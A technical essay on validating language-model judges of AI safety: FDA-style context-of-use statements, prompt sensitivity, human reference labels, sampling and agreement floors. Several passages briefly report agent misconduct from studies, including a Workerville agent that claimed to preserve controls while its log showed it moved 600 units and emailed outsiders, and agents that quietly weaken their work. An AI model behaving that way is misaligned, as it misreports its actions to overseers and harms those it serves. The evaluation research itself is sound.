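No regulator has published a form for judges of AI outputs. The fields proposed here combine FDA's template with two checklists for language-model judges, one from Abou Mrad and colleagues and one from *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026).

The statement starts with the endpoint, including its unit and its definition of unsafe. If one reply out of ten in a conversation is harmful, the rate is 10% when the unit is the reply and 100% when it is the conversation. The statement then describes the target systems, with their system prompts and any tools they can use, and the conversations, including who wrote the prompts, in which languages, and how long the transcripts run. For long exchanges, Abou Mrad and colleagues also want to know how much of the earlier conversation the judge was given, because that changes its results.

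The judge's configuration is the longest field. It covers everything evaluators freeze in a locked judge, including any worked examples, how software prepares the transcript, and the rule for combining several item scores into one label. Chehbouni and colleagues add the date of access, since vendors update or withdraw models without notice, and complain that some published studies name their judge only as "ChatGPT". The remaining fields are the judge's role and the decision its scores will inform.

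*LLJ Cards* has 45 questions, including one on the judge's "context of use" (question 7). Chehbouni and colleagues use the term more narrowly than FDA does, to mean whether the judge runs in production or in an academic study, who pays for it, and when. Other questions cover the criteria, the configuration and the harm that wrong results could cause. An evaluator who answered all 45 would have most of the material for a use statement, but the cards set no condition that a judge must meet before anyone relies on it.

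### How much depends on the prompt

The audit of clinical scribes that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite shows why the configuration has to include every word of the prompt. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. A language model searched the notes and kept 5,898 possible errors that it rated important enough to review. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. After this step, 618 possible errors remained.

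To isolate the effect of the instruction, Fox and colleagues had the harsher of the two reviewing models review 115 of the notes again, containing 1,295 candidate errors, with the same evidence and settings but a new instruction. The original instruction was to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible, and included the line "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain". The new instruction was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

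| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new, more lenient instruction changed 902 candidates from refuted to confirmed and none from confirmed to refuted. The share of candidates confirmed differed between products by a factor of 4.5 under the strict instruction and 1.2 under the lenient one, and two of the three products swapped ranks.

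Fox and colleagues say that neither 9.3% nor 79.0% is the true rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 candidates that the strict panel had rejected and called all 13 genuine errors, which suggests that the strict instruction was too strict. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they reviewed, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever they saw. Fox and colleagues also sell evaluation tools, so they have an interest in making buyers worry about this. They have released the prompts and verdicts, though, so others can repeat the comparison.

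The two instructions differ mainly on what to do in case of doubt and on how minor an error can be and still count. A safety judge's definition of "unsafe" has to cover both points, or whoever writes the prompt will decide them, perhaps without noticing.

A judge may not apply a definition written into its prompt. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a benchmark that gave judges modified definitions of safety. The judges changed about 5% of their labels on average, but following the new definitions would have changed more than 15%. Presenting the same rubric as a neutral classification task more than doubled their responsiveness. This result is compatible with the scribe audit because Fox and colleagues changed the burden of proof, whereas the benchmark required models to depart from a safety boundary they had learned in training. An evaluator who edits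 a definition therefore has to test the judge with the edited definition. Reynolds would treat most such edits as creating a new measuring tool, except for prompt variants that the evaluator declared beforehand.

### Faults that FDA sees often

FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (January 2026) lists ten frequent faults, six of which have a fairly direct counterpart for judges.

| Fault in a biomarker statement | Counterpart in a judge's statement |
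|---|---|
| It covers many populations and diseases | "Detects harmful outputs from language models" |
| It contains several uses | One statement for scoring release tests, filtering live traffic and training the model |
| It does not define the patients | No description of the target systems or the test conversations |
| It concerns an exploratory endpoint with no regulatory use | A score on a dashboard, with no decision attached |
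| It shows no benefit over existing tools | No comparison with human readers or with a judge already in use |
| It lacks a scientific rationale | No reason to think that what the rubric calls unsafe leads to harm |

FDA also turns away biomarkers that serve only a company's internal decisions, because its qualification program exists to support regulatory decisions. A developer can reasonably use a judge for internal work, such as checking whether last week's change made things worse, but it needs a separate context-of-use statement before it cites the same scores publicly as evidence of safety.

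It is especially easy to state the context of use too broadly for a language model judge, because the same judge will return a label for any transcript in any language. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that researchers often assume earlier studies have validated a judge and use it on new tasks without testing it again. Reynolds states a narrower use for a benchmark of 18 test items, which is to diagnose faults in test items, rubrics and named model configurations. Reynolds rules out using the benchmark to certify a model for deployment, rank vendors or produce a general safety score, and says that each of those uses would need its own evidence.

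If each statement is narrow, an evaluator will need many of them. Ten harms in ten languages, with separate statements for release tests and for training, already require 200. Much of the evidence for one statement will probably be relevant to similar ones, but the evaluator has to argue that relevance case by case.

### Role and the cost of an error

FDA's approach to AI models in drug applications is one way to decide how much evidence a use requires. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers models that produce data about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and defines a model's context of use as its "specific role and scope". According to C&M Health Law's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025), the risk of relying on a model combines model influence, which is how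 much the model contributes relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the results of a wrong decision would be. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes a matrix with these two as its axes. As with biomarkers, FDA expects stricter acceptance criteria as the risk rises, and EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) also call for validation in proportion to risk.

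Whether a judge is good enough can depend on its role. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are unsafe, and a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 80 unsafe conversations and 495 safe ones.

If the judge's role is to find cases for human review, this is a good result. Reviewers read 575 transcripts instead of 10,000 and find 80 real cases to study. The false alarms take some time to read. The 20 missed cases matter less, as long as nobody claims the search was complete.

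If the judge's score determines whether a model is released, the same performance is poor, because the judge flags 5.75% of conversations when only 1% are unsafe. If the developer then halves the number of unsafe conversations to 50, the judge still flags about 538, or 5.4%, so a large improvement in safety barely changes the flagged share. An evaluator can correct for these errors, but only with good estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A team that only wanted cases to study would not need those estimates.

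A judge used as a first screen falls in between. People check every flag, so false alarms never reach the reported figure, but nobody reads the conversations the judge passes, so the evaluator would report 80 cases instead of 100. The main evidence needed is an estimate of how many cases the judge misses, based on a random sample of the conversations it passed. For clinical judges, Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for less evidence when a judge only informs people and more when it shapes or selects what happens next. They put a judge that decides which cases get reviewed in the more demanding group, even if a clinician makes every later decision.

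When a judge assists a reviewer, the statement should specify what the reviewer sees and can change, because AIM-NASH's pathologists had little power to overrule the model. Even a reviewer with full authority may defer to the judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Reviewers who label a transcript before they see the judge's verdict avoid this problem, but they must read every transcript in full.

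Other proposals tie evidence to use. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes tiers of clinical risk for medical judges. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) discusses a system that monitors whether language models comply with regulations. It reports agreement rates of 50% to 80% and suggests these may be acceptable for internal monitoring but not in place of a formal legal audit. Agreement of 50% seems too low even for monitoring, since a coin toss would match an evenly split yes-or-no label half the time.

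FDA's advice to start with a narrow use applies to a judge's role too. At a meeting on cancer trials, described in Friends of Cancer Research's *Meeting Recap*, the radiologist Larry Schwartz proposed that AI tools for measuring tumors start as assistants to human readers and later become independent readers. If a safety judge starts as an assistant, the labels its human reviewers produce can become evidence for using it independently, provided they also label a random sample of conversations the judge did not flag. Otherwise the evidence will contain few of the judge's misses.

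### Preference judges need their own statement

Suppose the old version of a chat assistant writes a complete phishing email in each of 100 test conversations, and the new version writes the same emails with a few spelling mistakes. A preference judge that compares only safety could choose the new version all 100 times, even though both versions give harmful help every time.

Reward models have the same limitation. Developers commonly train them on the assumption that the probability of reply A winning against reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

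P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the predicted comparisons stay the same. An evaluator can therefore learn from the comparisons which replies are better and by how much, but not the score at which a reply becomes safe. The evaluator can find that cut-off by having people label replies as safe or unsafe. With a cut-off, the model works as an absolute judge and needs the same evidence as any other absolute judge.

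The training data may not contain a clear definition of safety either. Chehbouni and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers who collected an influential set of "harmlessness" preferences deliberately left the word undefined to encourage diverse views. Later work found that such datasets still tend to reflect Western and majority perspectives.

The context-of-use statement for a preference judge should name the two versions being compared and the prompts they share. It should say whether "better" means safer or better overall, because a helpful answer to a dangerous request may win if "better" means better overall. It also needs rules for pairs in which both replies are unsafe and for the order in which the judge sees the replies. The judge's results can support only the claim that one version did less harm than the other on those prompts. That may be enough to choose between the two versions,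 but not to release the preferred one.

### An example: help with fraud

The following statement is constructed. It applies FDA's format to a judge for an imaginary chat assistant, A, and fits within the 500 characters.

> The judge is the sole scorer and is used to estimate the share of test conversations in which each version of chat assistant A gives usable help with fraud. The estimate informs the decision whether to release that version. This context of use covers text-only English conversations of 2 to 20 turns with testers who seek help with a fraud, openly or under a cover story. It does not cover other assistants or languages, tool use, live users, or use of the scores to train or tune A.

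A longer record fills in the fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | Share of test conversations in which A gives usable help with fraud at least once |
| Definition of unsafe | A supplies text, steps or advice that someone could use, with little or no editing, to trick a person out of money, account access or personal data. Help spread over several turns counts as a whole, and a later warning does not cancel it. A general explanation of how a scam works is safe. Doubtful cases count as unsafe. |
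| Target systems | Release candidates of A with the system prompt that customers will get, and no tools |
| Conversations | English, 2 to 20 turns, on phishing, fake invoices, investment scams and romance scams |
| Judge | One dated version of a language model from a different family than A; fixed prompt, rubric and settings; the whole transcript in one call; a label of safe or unsafe. A person labels any transcript for which the judge returns neither. |
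| Role | Scores the full test set. People label a random sample to check the judge but do not review its other labels. |
| Decision | Whether the new version of A may go on general release |

The unit of judgment is the whole conversation because a tester can obtain fraudulent material in pieces. The tester might ask A to write a bank's letter to a character in a novel, then to remove the character's name, and then to add a link and a line about a frozen account. No single reply has to look alarming for the tester to end up with a phishing email.

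The rule on cover stories works because every tester in this set wants help with a fraud. A's real customers include novelists and companies that send mock phishing emails to train their staff. The judge would probably label many of their conversations unsafe, so the statement excludes live users. A judge for live traffic would need a different definition and its own reference labels.

This use is at the demanding end of the scale because the judge supplies nearly all the evidence on the endpoint, and a miss could help a system that assists fraudsters reach millions of people. False alarms can also do harm by delaying a version that is safer than the one already on sale. The definition has one advantage over those for many other harms, because fraud investigators can compare A's replies with messages that criminals have used.

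FDA's decision tree would have few branches here. The locked judge scores every conversation, and evaluators use the human-labeled sample to estimate how often it errs and to calculate the endpoint. The people responsible for the release then compare the result, with its margin of error, against a limit they wrote down before the test. If the judge fails its own checks, the evaluators report no figure, and the developer must pay people to read the transcripts or decide without a figure.

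## Building the human reference labels

Every accuracy figure for the fraud judge will depend on the reference labels that people give to a sample of conversations. Errors in those labels can make a good judge look poor, and will make a judge that shares the raters' mistakes look more accurate than it is.

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao et al., 2026) has one of the more careful sets of reference labels. The study placed AI agents in a simulated company, gave them office tasks, and varied how managers and colleagues behaved. Three judges scored three endpoints: whether the agent disclosed protected information, carried out a destructive operation, or quietly did poor work. For each endpoint, three researchers labeled records until they had 100 safe and 100 unsafe ones.

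### Rubric, raters and blinding

Raters and judge should work from the same written rubric, which has to settle borderline cases. In Workerville, disclosure is unsafe only if protected information reached someone who had no right to it. Opening the protected file is safe, and so is a failed attempt to send it. Each task's specification names the protected information and the people who aren't allowed to have it, so two raters reading the same log should rarely disagree. The rule for poor work is looser, because raters must decide whether the agent "materially" weakened what it delivered. The judge made 10 errors in 200 records on that endpoint, compared with 4 for disclosure and 5 for destructive operations.

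*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) uses SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of news summaries, to show the problem with giving judges and human raters different rubrics. The original raters looked at five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5. Researchers who later used these ratings to check judges had the judge score one summary alone or choose between two, often on another scale, and some changed or dropped the definition of fluency. Poor agreement with the human ratings could then mean either that the judge was bad or that it had been given a different task.

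Raters should see the whole record, even if the judge sees only part of it. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) describes a platform for testing how models respond to attempts to extract harmful help. Its judge and human raters both saw one reply at a time, without the earlier conversation. Comparing their labels shows whether the judge reads a single reply as a person would, but it can't reveal harm that builds up over several turns, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge the judge may miss. In the fraud example, raters who saw only the last reply would overlook the phishing email that the tester had assembled piece by piece. Luo and colleagues gave their raters the complete record and the judge an extract, which is better.

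The raters also need to know the subject. A fraud investigator can recognize the details that make a fake invoice convincing, which a software engineer might miss. Raters should be independent of the people who built the judge. Workerville's six raters all belonged to the research team, but the three who labeled worked examples for the judge took no part in validating it. If a judge will be used to decide whether to release a product, it would be better to hire raters from outside the developer.

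Raters should not see the judge's label before they give their own, since the mammography study mentioned earlier showed how easily a wrong suggestion misleads experts. Hiding which version of the target system wrote the text also helps, because a rater who expects the newer version to be safer may give it the benefit of the doubt. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026), two physicians checked a judge of answers to questions about patients' records without being told whether the model had used extended reasoning.

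At least two people should label each item independently, because a single label doesn't show how often another competent person would disagree. Evaluators then need a way to resolve disagreements. PathAI used a third pathologist who did not know what the first two had disagreed about, while Workerville's raters discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Discussion can bring out evidence that one person overlooked, but the most confident rater may also persuade the others without good reason. Luo and colleagues don't report how often their raters disagreed before the discussion, so readers cannot tell how hard the labels were to assign. Evaluators should publish the initial labels along with the final ones.

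### Keeping the test set apart

Each Workerville judge looks up the three most similar cases in a bank of human-labeled examples before it decides. The banks hold 241, 238 and 477 examples, and Luo and colleagues kept every validation record out of them. Otherwise, a judge could have been tested on cases whose answers it had been given.

They did, however, use the validation records to choose the judge's underlying model from three candidates. The chosen model's accuracy was 98.0%, 97.5% and 95.0% on the three endpoints, 2 to 3 percentage points above the others. Part of such a lead may be luck, so a chosen model's score on the records used to select it tends to be slightly too high. The effect is probably small here because the same model led on all three endpoints.

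In a cleaner design, evaluators use one labeled set to write the judge's prompt and choose its model and threshold, and test the judge on a second set only after those choices are final. If they then change the prompt because they dislike the result, the second set has become tuning data and they need a third.

### Choosing which outputs to label

The simplest sample is a random one, but if 1% of conversations are unsafe, a random sample of 500 will contain only about five unsafe ones. A judge that catches four of the five has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to over 99%. If it catches 80 of 100 unsafe conversations, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. Finding 100 unsafe conversations by random sampling would require labeling about 10,000.

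Random sampling works well when failures are common. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants notice everyday dangers, such as a cutting board that held raw chicken earlier in the conversation. The 16 models handled the danger safely in 57% of cases on average, so a random sample of 300 conversations should contain about 130 failures. But that sample would give little evidence of how well the judge scores the safest model, which failed about 7% of the time. If the sample were spread evenly across the models, it would include about 19 of that model's conversations and perhaps one or two of its failures.

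When failures are rare, evaluators can oversample them. What they can then read directly from the sample depends on how they chose the items.

| How evaluators choose items | What the sample estimates directly | What they must reweight |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Everything, though imprecisely if unsafe cases are rare | Nothing |
| Fixed numbers of safe and unsafe reference labels | Sensitivity and specificity | Overall agreement, kappa, and the share of flags that are correct |
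| Fixed numbers for each label the judge gave | The share of flags, and of passes, that are correct | Overall agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity |

#### Balanced by reference label

Workerville's sets are balanced by reference label. Luo and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a score that ignores true negatives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For poor work, accuracy was 95.0% and F1 was 95.2%. The judge's 10 errors must therefore have been either nine false alarms and one miss (99% sensitivity, 91% specificity) or ten false alarms and no misses (100% sensitivity, 90% specificity).

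Sensitivity and specificity can carry over to a set with a different share of unsafe records, if the records are otherwise similar, but accuracy cannot. A judge with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 91% is right 95% of the time on a balanced set. If only 5% of the records were unsafe, it would be right about 91% of the time, and 63% of the records it flagged would be safe, which an evaluator who quoted only the 95% would not reveal.

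#### Stratified by the judge's label

The MUSE judge sorts replies into five levels: Compliance (the model gives the harmful help), Partial Compliance, Indirect Refusal, Direct Refusal and Non-Responsive. Wang and colleagues drew 50 replies from each of the first two levels and 40 from the other three combined. Their published results imply these counts for full Compliance:

| | People: Compliance | People: any other level |
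|---|---|---|
| **Judge: Compliance** | 29 | 21 |
| **Judge: any other level** | 2 | 88 |

Judge and people agree on 117 of the 140 replies, or 84%, with a kappa of 0.61. The sample contains far more borderline replies than MUSE normally produces, so Wang and colleagues reweighted it. For overall agreement, the calculation is

agreement = Σ Wₛ × aₛ

where Wₛ is the share of all replies to which the judge gives label s, and aₛ is the agreement within that group. Agreement rises to 98% and kappa to 0.67, because clear refusals now count in proportion to how common they are.

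Sensitivity, by contrast, falls after reweighting. It is 94% in the sample (29 of 31), but the two misses come from the groups that make up nearly all replies, so each miss represents many more replies than each hit does. Wang and colleagues don't report a reweighted sensitivity, but their other reweighted figures imply that it is roughly 80% to 84%. The share of Compliance flags that people accepted stays at 58% because all of those flags come from one group.

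An estimate based on two misses is unreliable. To find more misses, evaluators can label more of the replies that the judge passed, concentrating on those that scored just below its threshold or that a different judge flagged. Basu similarly oversampled answers on which the judge reported low confidence. If evaluators know each item's chance of entering the sample, they can correct for this selection by weighting the item by one divided by that chance. They cannot correct for a sample drawn only from replies the judge flagged, because it contains no misses.

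Wang and colleagues also had people label 30 replies that the judge never scored because a content filter had blocked the request. All 30 were refusals or unusable answers. This check matters because a filter could easily block the most harmful replies and remove them from the results.

### When raters disagree

Two raters labeled 50 of the MUSE replies, and their kappa on full Compliance was 0.56, slightly below the 0.61 between the judge and people. This doesn't show that the judge is as good as a person, because the two figures come from different samples, and Wang and colleagues decline to rank them. The order also reverses when Partial Compliance counts as unsafe, with agreement of 0.69 between people and 0.57 between the judge and people. Small samples weaken such comparisons further. In Basu's study, the kappa between two physicians on 100 answers had a 95% confidence interval from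 0.35 to 0.77.

A larger gap in the judge's favor would still need interpreting. Suppose two people each label 90% of a set of yes-or-no items correctly and make unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 82% of the items. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, will agree with each of them on 86%. So a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other because it is more accurate, or because it has picked up a bias that most of the raters share. The agreement figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

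Some disagreement comes from raters applying different standards, and adding more raters won't fix that. One of Basu's physicians accepted an answer if its core matched the reference answer. The other required complete agreement in substance. The judge accepted 14 of the 100 answers, the strict physician 13 and the lenient one 26.

| Comparison | Kappa (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Judge and strict physician | 0.957 (0.874 to 1.000) |
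| Judge and lenient physician | 0.572 (0.364 to 0.780) |
| The two physicians | 0.559 (0.345 to 0.773) |

Basu had set a minimum kappa of 0.70, which the judge meets with one physician but not with the other. Basu treats the comparison with the strict physician as the main result because the study had specified the strict standard in advance. This is reasonable if anyone quoting the results also states the standard, since the share of answers counted as correct in this sample doubles under the lenient one. But only one physician applied each standard, so nobody knows whether a second strict physician would have agreed with the first. The figure of 0.559 reflects both the difference in standards and ordinary human error.

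The evaluator should settle the rubric's standard before the main labeling begins. A pilot round of perhaps 50 items, with raters giving a reason for each label, would show where they are applying different rules. Even then, an informed person could defend either label on some items. Raters could mark these as open, and the evaluator could report the judge's agreement with the raters twice, first counting the judge as right on every open item and then as wrong on every one. If the two figures are far apart, the endpoint may be too vague to score.

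### How recent studies validated their judges

The table compares six studies from 2026 on AI safety and reliability, two of which are introduced here. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored models' reasoning and final answers against twenty safety principles. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models warn business users that a correlation may not reflect cause and effect.

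| Study | Items | Raters | Blind to the judge's label? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 200 records for each of three endpoints | Three from the research team, then consensus | Not stated | Accuracy 95.0% to 98.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 140 replies, 50 with two human labels | Members of the research team | Not stated | Kappa 0.61, or 0.67 reweighted |
| Basu | 100 answers | Two physicians with different standards | Not stated | Kappa 0.957 and 0.572 |
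| Li and colleagues | 80 texts, each scored on 20 principles | Three | Not stated | Kappa 0.71 for reasoning, 0.74 for answers |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 conversations | Number not stated | No, at least where labels differed | 89.7% agreement on safety |
| Okumura | 50 responses | The author | Yes | Kappa 0.786 |

Only Okumura reports hiding the judge's scores from the rater, but the study's only rater was its author. An author usually knows the rubric better than anyone and may also hope for a particular result. The 50 rated responses all came from the same model, one of four tested, and from one of two conditions, in which users asked for practical advice. Okumura's main finding is that models are far less cautious in that condition than when the same question is framed academically. Nobody checked the judge on the academic answers, and if it scored those too generously, it exaggerated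 the difference.

Deng and colleagues report agreement after people had reviewed the cases in which they and the judge differed. Rechecking only those cases can raise agreement or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. For instance, if raters had first disagreed with the judge on 45 of the 300 conversations and then changed their minds on 14, agreement would have risen from 85% to the published 89.7%. Some of those changes might be corrections, but nobody would recheck the cases in which the raters and the judge made the same mistake. The fix is to review a random sample of agreements along with the disagreements, without telling reviewers which are which. This matters more than usual here because the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the models under test and had the highest safety score.

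The 1,600 scores that Li and colleagues compare come from only 80 texts, which is too few to cover twenty kinds of harm well. Many of the scores must also have been easy to assign because the principle clearly didn't apply to the text, as when scoring a question about poisoning someone's food for copyright infringement. Judges and people gave exactly the same score on a 1-to-5 scale about 86% of the time, but that average includes all the irrelevant principles. Separate results for each principle, limited to the texts where it was relevant, would be more informative.

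None of the six had two outside raters independently label every item without seeing the judge's label. Doing so wouldn't take especially long. For 400 conversations at two minutes each, two raters would need about 27 hours in total, plus time to settle disagreements.

### Is agreement with people enough?

Much of the case for automated judges rests on convergent validity, meaning that a new measure tracks one that people already accept. Chehbouni and colleagues argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that this proves little if the accepted measure is itself poor. They cite a review of twenty years of human ratings of machine-written text, which found undefined criteria and vague instructions to raters. On this view, a judge may agree with people about a quantity that nobody has defined. They also cite evidence that a judge's correlation with human ratings can look artificially high when the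 raters are very uncertain.

The critics are right about bad labels, but much of their criticism concerns ratings collected with loose instructions or reused from a different task. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves call for better evaluation practice and see real value in judges that are used properly. They quote an older requirement that researchers first show that human judgments "can be reliably elicited". Researchers can test this for a particular endpoint by collecting independent labels under a written rubric. Since most harmful replies have no later outcome to check, a judge that often disagrees with such labels needs a strong justification.

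Agreement is therefore necessary for most safety endpoints, but not sufficient, because raters and the judge can make the same mistake. Evaluators can look for shared mistakes by including items whose correct label they know from another source, such as Workerville's logs. In one run, an agent wrote that it was preserving controls, but the log showed that it had transferred 600 units to a temporary address and sent five emails to outsiders. Someone who read only the agent's messages might have called the run safe.

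For the fraud judge, evaluators could include messages that criminals have used successfully among those the investigators label. If the investigators label many of these messages safe, the rubric or the investigators are at fault, and the evaluators should correct the problem before measuring how well the judge agrees with the investigators' labels.

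## Setting the agreement floor

Before comparing the judge's labels with the fraud investigators' final reference labels, the evaluators should write down an agreement floor, the lowest agreement between the two at which the judge may score the endpoint. They could choose a fixed number, such as a kappa of 0.6. They could also require the judge to do about as well as a human rater, or set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity according to the decision the scores will inform. The choice matters because the same judge can pass one kind of floor and fail another.

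### A fixed kappa

A fixed agreement floor, such as Basu's minimum of 0.70, is easy to state and compare across studies. But the usual cut-offs are conventions, and nobody has shown that any of them separates judges that are good enough from judges that aren't. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) notes that researchers have no established criterion for deciding from agreement scores whether a judge can replace people.

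Kappa also depends on how common unsafe outputs are in the labeled set. Suppose the fraud judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and that 2% of conversations are unsafe. In 10,000 conversations, it flags 180 of the 200 unsafe ones and 490 of the 9,800 safe ones. It agrees with the investigators on 9,490 conversations, or 94.9%. Since it flags 6.7% of all conversations, the agreement expected by chance is (0.067 × 0.02) + (0.933 × 0.98), or about 91.6%. Kappa is therefore about 0.40. Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are correct.

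| Share of conversations that are unsafe | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 95% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 67% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.14 | 8% |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row. With a floor of 0.6, the judge passes comfortably on a balanced set and fails on a random sample at 2% prevalence, so whoever chooses the sample can decide the result. Raw agreement is even less useful because it rises slightly as the flags become less trustworthy.

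On a balanced set, kappa equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a floor of 0.6 would admit a judge that never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of the conversations in which the assistant helps with fraud. When unsafe conversations are rare, kappa depends heavily on false alarms. At 2% prevalence, a judge that misses half of the unsafe conversations but has a specificity of 99.9% passes with a kappa of 0.64. Few people responsible for a safety test would choose that judge over the one in the table, which fails even though it misses only a tenth of the unsafe conversations.

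### Minimums based on the decision

A better place to start is the effect of each kind of error on the reported figure. If π is the prevalence, misses remove π × (1 − sensitivity) from the flagged share, and false alarms add (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) to it. If the evaluators can tolerate at most m in missed cases and a in false alarms, both as shares of all conversations, then

sensitivity ≥ 1 − m / π

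specificity ≥ 1 − a / (1 − π)

Suppose the developer will release a new version of the chat assistant only if it gives usable help with fraud in no more than 2% of test conversations. Nobody knows the true prevalence before the test, but the evaluators can use the 2% limit for π because errors matter most when the true rate is close to it. Suppose also that they will let misses lower the measured rate by up to 0.2 percentage points and false alarms raise it by up to 1 point. The judge then needs a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.99. The judge in the table is sensitive enough but not specific enough, since its false alarms alone add 4.9 points to a rate that must not exceed 2%.

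The evaluators could accept a lower specificity if they plan to correct the reported rate for the judge's errors, though the corrected figure will be less precise. If the judge only finds cases for people to read, the minimum specificity depends on how much time the readers have.

The formula from drug regulation for weighing misses against false alarms helps when changing the judge's threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, or the reverse. At 2% prevalence, one extra point of sensitivity finds two more unsafe conversations in every 10,000, while one extra point of specificity removes 98 false alarms. Giving up a point of specificity for a point of sensitivity is therefore worthwhile only if one miss is worse than 49 false alarms. If people check every flag and spend two minutes on each, 49 false alarms take a little over an hour and a half to read. That much reading seems justified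 to catch a ready-made phishing email that nobody would otherwise notice.

Setting the tolerances still takes judgment, and two careful teams could choose different ones. But the tolerances are easier to understand and challenge than a kappa of 0.6.

### How many labeled cases a floor needs

A judge that catches 90 of 100 unsafe conversations has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the lower 95% confidence bound is only about 84%. This result supports a floor of 80% but not 90%. Evaluators should require the lower bound to exceed the floor. If they compared the estimate with the floor instead, a judge whose true sensitivity was slightly below the floor could still pass nearly half the time, and more often if its developer could retest it on a new sample.

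Evaluators need the fewest unsafe cases when the judge misses none of them. If the judge's true sensitivity is s, the chance that it catches all n unsafe cases is sⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 0.90, the evaluators need enough cases that a judge with a sensitivity of exactly 0.90 would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. That chance is 5.2% with 28 cases and 4.7% with 29, so they need 29. For a floor of 0.95, they need 59.

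| Misses | Unsafe cases needed for a floor of 0.90 | Unsafe cases needed for a floor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The evaluators have to choose a row in advance. If they start with 29 cases, find a miss and then add 17 more, they have given the judge two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

These are minimums, and a good judge can easily fail such a small test. A judge with a true sensitivity of 0.95 has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 cases. Evaluators need nearly 200 unsafe cases to have about an 80% chance of showing that this judge's sensitivity is above 0.90. If 2% of conversations are unsafe, they must either oversample unsafe conversations or label almost 10,000 conversations. Safe cases are easier to find, but supporting a specificity above 0.99 takes 299 of them with no false alarms.

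The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten conversations that use variations of the same fake invoice provide little more evidence than one, because a judge that misses the first will probably miss the rest. In a small pilot, three models were given the same 18 test items, producing 54 outputs. Reynolds allowed for the dependence between outputs by resampling items rather than individual outputs to calculate confidence intervals. The judge's kappa for policy compliance was 0.45, but the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.81, which is too wide to support a useful floor.

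An overall floor can also hide a weakness in one part of the endpoint. The fraud test covers phishing, fake invoices, investment scams and romance scams. If only 15 of 59 unsafe cases are romance scams and the judge catches them all, the evaluators can claim a sensitivity of only about 82% for that group. They can either collect more romance scam cases or state that the judge has met the floor only for fraud as a whole.

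### Comparing the judge with human raters

PathAI required AIM-NASH's kappa to be no more than 0.1 below that of individual pathologists. A relative floor like this allows for hard tasks, where it would be odd to reject a judge for missing a level of agreement that no expert reaches. Two statistical tests apply the idea to language models, and neither needs adjudicated labels.

#### The Alternative Annotator Test

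In the version that Calderon and colleagues published in 2025, at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. Suppose three investigators do this for the fraud endpoint. The evaluator sets the first investigator aside and, for each conversation, calculates what share of the other two gave the same label as the judge and what share gave the same label as the first investigator. The conversation counts for the judge or the first investigator, whichever has the higher share, or for both if they tie.

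The share of conversations that count for the judge is ρ_J, and the share that count for the investigator is ρ_H. The evaluator then tests

H₀: ρ_J ≤ ρ_H − ε

H₁: ρ_J > ρ_H − ε

Human labels cost more, so a judge that does slightly worse than a person may still be worth using, and ε allows for this. The evaluator gets a p-value from a paired t-test on the differences for each conversation, or from a rank-based test if there are fewer than 30 items. The evaluator repeats this for each investigator and corrects for running several related tests, which keeps the expected share of wins that are false at 5% or less. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the investigators, which means two of the three. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for high-stakes uses. When they tried six language models on ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets.

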